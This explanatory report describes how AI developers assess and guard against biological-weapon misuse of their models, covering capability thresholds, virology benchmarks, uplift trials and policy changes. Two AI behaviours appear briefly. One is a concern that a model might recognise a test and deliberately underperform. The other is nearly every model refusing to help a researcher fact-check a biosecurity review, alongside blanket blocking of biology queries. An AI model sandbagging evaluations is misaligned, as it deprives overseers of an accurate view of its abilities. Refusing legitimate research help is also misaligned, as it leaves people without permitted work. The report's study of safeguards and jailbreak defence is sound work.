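# AI Models and Biology: Safeguards Against Misuse and Their Limits

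## Why is biology so hard for AI safeguards?

Biology safeguards for AI are the measures that developers and governments take to keep AI models from helping someone make a biological weapon, which is a disease-causing organism or toxin that a person prepares and releases to do harm. Most of the concern is about general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. These models can learn biology without anyone deliberately teaching it to them, because the huge collections of text they are trained on include scientific papers, books and online discussions among biologists. Every safety framework that a leading AI developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops Claude.

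Removing dangerous biological knowledge from AI models would also remove much of their value to medicine, because knowledge and tools in biology are often dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen (disease-causing organism) to make a live vaccine against it. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the toxic components that make a person's blood pressure crash. In both cases, someone who watched only the laboratory work would see people producing something dangerous.

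AI tools for biology can also be used for both good and harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts how researchers used models trained on protein sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The review also describes how researchers used a model built for drug discovery to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

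### What biology gains from AI

AI models are already benefiting biological research. In December 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published the results of a wet-lab experiment, meaning one in which people handle real biological materials. Its model GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine and harmless procedure for copying DNA, human scientists carried them out, and the model used the new data to propose further changes. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA. The gain is specific to that set-up, and OpenAI does not expect the new reaction it relies on to replace the standard one for most purposes. In a later project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots run the experiments,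 and reduced the cost of producing protein.

Protein design followed in November 2026. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so designers want new molecules that bind a chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Specialised biology models helped by supplying the amino-acid sequences and choosing the candidates. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a hit rate of 19% in its original paper, though the two figures come from separate experiments. The general-purpose models did better at reworking existing molecules. When they redesigned the binding regions of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions still bound. Anthropic's Claude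 models designed proteins that bound 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

A hit rate of one in nine is useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates and keep the ones that work, so a developer that blocks all biology queries gives up something valuable. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model, and described this as a trade-off that it knew would frustrate legitimate users.

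### Why the dangerous part is hard to fence off

A request reaches a model as text, and the text rarely shows who wrote it or why. A student before an exam, a virologist with a stalled experiment and an attacker can all type the same question about how a virus infects a cell. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Identity checks help only partly, because a malicious insider in a real laboratory would pass them. Well-meaning users can also pose risks. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes "gray zone" actors: hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers who work with dangerous materials at the margins of the usual safety rules. They mean no harm or have ambiguous aims, and AI may increase their number.

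Only a tiny part of biology could contribute to a catastrophe, but that part has no clear boundary. Chan and colleagues point out that predicting a protein's shape, designing a protein and producing a living organism are separate achievements. An organism would also need several unusual properties at once to threaten large numbers of people. Yet the methods for working toward such an organism are the everyday methods of medical research. Developers and policymakers have not agreed on which model abilities are too dangerous. Anthropic allows for this with a safety margin, so its filter for Fable 5 blocks some requests that are very likely benign as well as those that are harmful or dual-use.

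Because attackers are so rare, a filter for dangerous requests can be accurate by ordinary standards and still mostly stop innocent people. As an invented example, suppose that one biology request in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and that a filter catches 99% of those requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and, almost always, the attacker's.

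Biological weapons are harder to control at the source than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, specialised plants to produce, so governments can guard and count the material. Many pathogens, by contrast, occur in nature, a small sample can grow into a larger one, and the equipment is on sale because hospitals and drug companies need it. The closest thing biology has to a similar control point is DNA synthesis, the step at which a sequence on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the sequence. But screening practices vary between companies, and benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA without ordering it. Anthropic adds that cheaper synthesis and standardised laboratory kits have weakened material barriers that once protected society unintentionally.

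Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, accepts that the technology is easy to buy but argues that the real barrier to making biological weapons is expertise. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says analysts overlook this barrier because the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads them. They see that anyone can buy the equipment and conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make.

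Developers also have little chance to learn from failure. The maker of a spam filter sees thousands of missed messages a day and corrects for them. Laboratory accidents offer some of that feedback because they are frequent and usually minor, whereas deliberate misuse is rarer and often more severe, as GovAI notes. Anthropic classes AI-assisted biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios. A virus used in an attack could spread far beyond its first victims. Developers therefore decide on safeguards before there is a disaster to study. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejects waiting for an event before deciding how much protection is enough.

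That leaves developers dependent on indirect evidence. OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test, and that they cannot firmly predict real-world misuse. A year without an attack is little evidence that safeguards work, because it could equally mean that nobody competent tried. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that rules built on worst cases often reflect fears rather than data, and argues that governments should first study what scientists can do with AI in their laboratories. Such studies could show whether a worst case is plausible, but they take time, and developers release new models in the meantime.

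### Why information is not yet a weapon

Making a weapon requires materials, equipment and tacit knowledge as well as instructions. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes it as muscle memory and sense memory, which people pick up from mentors at the bench. For example, an experienced scientist may recognise from a slight change in appearance that a reaction is ready, and may never have thought to write that down.

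The Soviet Union's weapons programme shows how much skill can matter even when written instructions are available. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts that a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of testing. The resulting weapon differed from the original. She argues that some of the missing skill belonged to individuals and some to teams, and that a team's shared knowledge, which no single member holds, tends to disappear when the team breaks up. She adds that turning a laboratory organism into a weapon requires other skills at every later stage of development, and that each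 stage can ruin the material.

The Stepnogorsk factory was a state enterprise with military aims, so its troubles are not a direct guide to those of a small group that would settle for less. Its staff also could not put questions to the documents they had, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI model can respond while the work is going on. Anthropic stresses this difference when it compares AI with manuals and websites. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, likewise thinks that language models and open-source biology tools can substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

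The disagreement is about how much tacit knowledge experts could put into words if asked at the right moment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they could do this with only one kind of tacit knowledge. She says that a novice cannot recognise the errors in AI-generated guidance, and that even flawless guidance does not teach manual skill. The evidence so far gives her some support. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI gives uplift (an improvement over what people manage with other resources, such as the internet) mainly on digital tasks, while physical skill is still a substantial barrier in controlled laboratory trials.

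Robots could eventually weaken that barrier, but they had not removed it in OpenAI's work with GPT-5. A robot repeated part of the DNA-copying experiment and achieved almost the same relative improvement as human scientists, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies of successfully altered bacteria. OpenAI says the robot still has to master the nuances of handling cells by hand, among other things. OpenAI also considers the need for physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a remaining obstacle, but not an absolute one.

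### Novices and experts

Two threat models, or accounts of who might do what with AI's help, recur in the field. In one, a novice uses an AI model to recreate a known biological agent. In the other, a highly skilled person or a state programme uses it to attempt something new. The Belfer Center considers the most immediate risk to be that AI lowers barriers for inexperienced people.

Novices lack nearly everything, so a model could in principle help them a great deal by providing reliable information, a plan, and help when something goes wrong. Experts in the relevant field already have the foundations and would mostly gain speed and breadth. People with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. For states, the relative gain is probably smaller still, but Chan and colleagues caution that a modest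 improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state has trained staff and advanced laboratories. They also report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that a laboratory then made and confirmed. Several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites.

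Safeguards affect novices and experts differently because the two groups need different things from a model. Withholding step-by-step detail hinders novices most, because they cannot supply it themselves. An expert can often fill in the steps and instead wants help with analysis or design, which is the same help a drug researcher wants. A safeguard strict enough to hold back a hostile expert will therefore tend to hinder legitimate experts too.

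### Layers of defence

No single measure deals with all of this, so developers combine several. OpenAI described its safeguards in June 2025. Refusal training teaches the model to decline explicitly harmful requests and to answer dual-use ones in general terms, without actionable steps. Separate monitoring systems watch for suspicious biological activity across its products and block answers that look unsafe, and human reviewers step in where necessary. OpenAI can suspend the accounts of people who misuse its models and, in egregious cases, may notify the police. It also authorises red-teamers to attack its defences and find weaknesses, pairing biologists with specialists in breaking AI safeguards because few people have both skills. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the monitoring.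 OpenAI works with two government bodies that test AI models: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has also studied AI's role in laboratory work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it planned to give vetted institutions access to more helpful models.

Developers publish only part of what they know about these defences. OpenAI says it is "holding back sensitive details" that could help people get around its safeguards. An exact list of what a filter blocks would show an attacker what to avoid, and a full account of a successful break could serve as instructions for the next one. Outsiders can therefore learn what kinds of safeguards exist and sometimes their success rates, but they often cannot repeat the tests behind those rates.

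## How do developers judge when a model needs biological safeguards?

Leading developers decide how much protection a model needs by comparing its abilities with capability thresholds. Each developer chooses these levels of ability in advance, and a model that reaches one must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar approach. When a company releases a model, it usually reports the comparison in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

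### What the thresholds say

OpenAI calls its main threshold for biology High. A model reaches it if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The next threshold up, Critical, includes helping experts develop a dangerous new threat.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes between known weapons and new ones. Its current definitions are in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is a less restricted version for vetted users. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-1 replaced CBRN-3, a threshold that was much the same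 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whose absence is currently the main barrier to new weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a well-funded team that would normally have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. If the team could use the model instead and still get all the way from design to deployment, the model has CB-2 capabilities.

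Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause severe additional expected harm. This is closer to the novice thresholds than to CB-2, although it describes attackers by their resources rather than their training.

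None of these definitions sets a numerical threshold, so someone at the company has to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help, and the tests only inform that decision.

What happens once a model crosses a threshold is more clearly defined. When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that label requests and answers as allowed or not allowed) and controls who may be exempt from them. It also pays outsiders who find weaknesses, gathers intelligence on threats, prepares to respond quickly to jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards), and protects the model's weights against theft.

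### Acting before the evidence is clear

Anthropic and OpenAI both first applied the safeguards before they had proof that a model had crossed the novice threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had been able to rule out that need, but it had warned that this might soon change. Its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard before it was sure a model required one, and to relax the standard later if tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. Acting early also gave Anthropic time to develop and refine the protections before it depended on them.

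Anthropic gave ASL-3's misuse safeguards a narrow aim, which was to prevent extended help through the whole process of making a weapon rather than to block every fact that anyone could look up. The security measures were broader, with more than 100 controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would have to send out a conspicuous amount of data, which Anthropic's security systems could detect and stop.

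Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already on the cusp of the threshold, and that the improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together bring a model to that level.

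OpenAI's test results at the time pointed in different directions:

- On 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments, every model tested beat the average human score of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o.
- On 108 open-ended questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, every model beat the score of 63% that marked the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

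Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that lacked the usual safeguards. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers who already had laboratory experience in another field. But they also found wrong details that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars, so the evidence did not give OpenAI a clear yes or no.

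The case for acting anyway is that adding safeguards too late could do more harm than adding them too early. A developer that adds them too early blocks some harmless requests and uses some computing power, but it can reverse the decision. If it adds them too late, someone may already have used the model for an attack. OpenAI had argued a month before the release that waiting for such an event was unacceptable. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, recommended the precautionary classification to other developers. Teran added that the real test would be how well the protections worked in practice.

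A less obvious drawback of precaution is that it can leave unanswered whether a model really crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time on the question in such cases. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The body of the card is more cautious, which fits the evidence better. There, Anthropic writes that full confidence is difficult, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having those capabilities, and that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than they are.

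In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, OpenAI determined that its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI no longer includes the caveat that it attached to this claim for ChatGPT agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the passage and notes that results on the tests for High had slipped slightly since the previous model.

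### What a virology test measures

Much of the evidence about novices comes from knowledge benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so developers can compare each new model's results with those of other models and human experts. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, which independently evaluates AI models for biological risks. The test's questions include images and deal with practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. An answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one, which helps explain why even specialists score low.

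GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It scored about the same on an updated version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain much of the result. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's own run.

The 61% figure is "refusal-corrected", meaning SecureBio left out the questions the model refused to answer. For example, suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 20 and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly. Its uncorrected score is 48%, because each refusal counts as a failure, and its refusal-corrected score is 60%. Without the correction, a model with strict safeguards could score poorly on questions it is able to answer. The corrected score can also mislead, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

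A refusal-corrected score therefore measures what a model knows, and is a poor measure of what an ordinary user could get from it. SecureBio obtained the 61% from a version with the biological classifiers switched off. Anthropic runs some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, for a similar reason. Both companies' published scores estimate the ability that would be available if the safeguards failed.

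Small differences between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the VCT, its model Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about three percentage points over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is no larger than these changes. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on human pathogens but worse on general molecular biology and on very specialised questions.

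The VCT also no longer helps developers tell which models need safeguards, because every leading model passes it easily. Anthropic considers a score notable if it equals or exceeds the expert average, which it puts at 22.1%, and its recent models score more than twice that.

### From a score to a danger

A model that beats virologists on a virology test may still be unable to do a virologist's work for an attacker. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews research on what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence. He worked for many years at Signature Science, a company that has helped both OpenAI and Anthropic assess their models.

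Comparing models with experts causes confusion. A virologist who scores 22% on the VCT can still grow a virus, which a model that scores 61% cannot do. The model's higher score shows only that it is better at answering this kind of question under these conditions.

A benchmark also gives the model a well-formed question, whereas a novice would have to know what to ask. When Anthropic asked some of its own science fellows to work with Mythos 5.1 on designing a harmful agent, the model contributed substantially, but the fellows had to use their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. In Anthropic's tests generally, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried the errors into their plans. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about novices.

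Some tests do not measure the ability that their names suggest. In one Anthropic test, a model has to design pieces of DNA that would get past synthesis companies' screening. The automatic scoring can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would have no biological function. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. In a newer OpenAI exercise, a model has to run several weeks of harmless laboratory work in simulation. According to passages reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), this exercise is much closer to real work, but OpenAI does not yet know what result should worry it.

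Benchmarks may also understate the danger. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or additional tools could bring out abilities that its testers missed. Mowshowitz worries that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

Turner's criticism shows that benchmarks are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it, not that the models are safe. A model that failed basic virology questions would be unlikely to guide a novice through a weapons project, so low scores once gave developers a good reason not to add safeguards. High scores remove that reason without showing that a model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI treat the loss of that reassurance as enough reason to add safeguards, which is a decision about how much risk to accept rather than a finding about biology.

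Biological safeguards can hinder people who study misuse. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the review, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject matter, so Turner gave up and checked the facts by hand.

### Judging help for experts

Quick tests are even less decisive for CB-2, because experts aren't held back by a shortage of facts. In one of the tests Anthropic uses, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data on RNA sequences, and the model had to predict how well other sequences would work and then design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. Anthropic calls this kind of ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

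Anthropic gives more weight to exercises with people. In one of these, five biologists with PhDs worked with specialists in using AI models to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap between experts and non-experts in this scenario, though specialists noticed technical details the model missed.

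Anthropic also asked outside experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Of three chemists, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. These scores cannot settle a close case because there were so few raters and the chemists disagreed so much.

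Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty but decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, mainly because the model has recurring weaknesses. It rarely produces ideas that experts consider new, and it tends to return to the same design however the user phrases the request. It accepts weak plans without challenging them, sometimes misreports what published papers found, and presents guesses as firm estimates. An experienced scientist can correct for these weaknesses, but a team that needed the model to replace such a scientist could not.

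These weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that most participants used, so Anthropic is somewhat less confident in its conclusion. It has again taken a precaution by restricting access to the dual-use research abilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly than for weaker models such as Opus 5, although neither Mythos model has the CB-2 designation. The same concern led to the near-total block on biology queries at the launch of Fable 5, so a model can now get extra safeguards before it reaches the threshold.

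Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, although the results had improved again. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would show in advance when a model will cross the threshold, because each new model is only modestly better than the last.

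OpenAI found similar limits in GPT-6.2 Astra. The company invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards and ask it open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. The experts judged the model weak at combining known biology into new threats. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but is not certain.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

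Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments, which required certain safeguards if a model reached a certain capability threshold. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public signal that persuaded other companies and governments to act. When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of the policy in February, it reported that the commitments had pushed it to build better safeguards, but that the thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks.

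Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where it cannot show whether a model's risk is low or high, and biology was its main example. Its models had come to pass most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. Passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its competitors to accept the same restrictions.

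Two further reasons had less to do with biology. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and come to favour competitiveness and growth. The old policy's higher levels might also have required protections that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

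The third version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic does not regard these goals as hard commitments, but it will publicly grade its own progress on them. This version also requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all of Anthropic's models and explains how their abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to one another. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted.

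Anthropic's old rule depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold, and in biology Anthropic could not tell. Its new approach, a published argument, discloses that uncertainty but is harder for outsiders to enforce than a fixed rule. It also relies more on Anthropic's own judgement, so the outside reviews matter more than before.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, replaced simple statements of the thresholds with more detailed ones, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It also disclosed that classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models from May 2025, when the company first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. As a result,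 Anthropic now rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as higher than before, though still "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic had correctly decided that its models needed the classifiers, and the rating changed because it had not applied them everywhere, not because of a new test score or a more capable model.

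## Does AI help untrained people do laboratory work?

A model's ability to help a novice make a weapon depends partly on whether people without laboratory training get further with AI than with a search engine. Researchers cannot determine this from knowledge tests, so they run human uplift trials. They give some people an AI model and the internet, give others the internet alone, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. In trials with models from 2025, AI helped novices a great deal in answering biology questions on a computer. It seems to have helped only modestly with laboratory work, and the evidence for that is much less certain.

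### Trials on paper

The first trials involved no laboratory work. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants, and RAND had teams plan imaginary attacks with or without a language model. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI found at most a mild improvement in accuracy and RAND found no clear difference in how workable the plans were. Neither result was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced the differences. RAND's researchers advised monitoring later models because AI was changing quickly.

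Anthropic later ran similar trials with its Claude 4 models and found a much clearer difference. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic reported that people with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and that their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other leading developers, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

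With groups that small, one or two unusually able members can change the average. A better plan also doesn't show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence.

Anthropic had already run a small wet-lab trial in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many believe. The trial was a weak test of AI's effect, though, because AI cannot help people much when they already succeed without it.

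### The Los Alamos pilot

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre best known for its work on nuclear weapons, announced a partnership with OpenAI to study how people use AI in a real laboratory. The results appeared in December 2025 in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes helping people describe an experiment from helping them carry it out, which it calls "real uplift". The pilot study tested whether real uplift could be measured.

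The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience and randomly split them into two groups of five. One group had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other had only the internet. Everyone tried to get laboratory bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. This exercise is harmless and common in biology. It took three days, and participants could continue each day only if the previous day's work had succeeded. Observers watched for safety, and an expert offered brief help to anyone who was stuck.

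On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five who used the internet without AI. The difference arose mainly on the second day, when three of five AI users succeeded but only one of the four remaining internet users did. A final chemical test, the strictest measure of success, found proinsulin in samples from two of the three AI users who finished and from the one internet user who did. Participants who failed could try again, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for those second attempts, so the first attempt is the safer comparison.

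With only ten participants, this result is weak evidence that AI helped. Four people finished on the first attempt, three of them in the AI group of five. If AI made no difference and the same four would have finished in either group, random assignment alone would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. This is because 55 of the 210 ways to pick four people out of ten include at least three from that group.

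While designing the study, the researchers watched volunteers use a multimodal version of ChatGPT, which could take in video and speech as well as text. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers also found the voice and video distracting, and generally ended up relying on text. The red-button errors seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1 for the main experiment, but o1's answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

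Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that future studies should focus on how uplift occurs rather than on statistical significance. They argue that a simple test of whether AI helps would not work, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would instead record where each person goes wrong and how the AI's advice contributed. They also recommend dividing a procedure into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that every participant provides evidence about every stage.

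Such observations can point to safeguards. The red-button errors showed how much novices depend on instructions for specific machines, so the researchers suggest that models could decline to give such instructions for common laboratory equipment. That would also inconvenience students who need the instructions for ordinary lab work. A more modest proposal is to use a few large studies to find out exactly which steps AI helps with, and then build simulated tests of those steps that developers can run on each new model.

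Their argument is strongest for studies as small as their own, which have almost no chance of reaching statistical significance. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs to know whether AI makes success more likely overall, and observing individuals cannot establish that. If people vary widely, a trial needs more participants.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a trial with 153 people between June and August 2025. It is the largest and longest trial of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work, funded it along with two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

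*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants did have some scientific background, as 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then randomly gave 77 people access to AI and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone.

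Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no other instruction. They were given a list of goals and had to find their own procedures and choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off, so they may have received more help than an ordinary user would. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

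The study had five tasks, all with low-risk materials. Three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The success rates were 4 ÷ 77 = 5.2% with AI and 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6% without. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean that AI made no difference. In this sample, AI users were about a fifth less likely to finish, but if two more of them had finished, their rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

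AI users did better on four of the five separate tasks, as Active Site's summary shows:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and AI users also reached that goal about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. This result deserves some caution because the researchers made several comparisons and this one excludes people who dropped out after random assignment.

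Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps, which suggests that AI helped people get started and progress further even when they did not finish. However, these results are not independent of each other, because someone who gets ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead.

### What the trial could have missed

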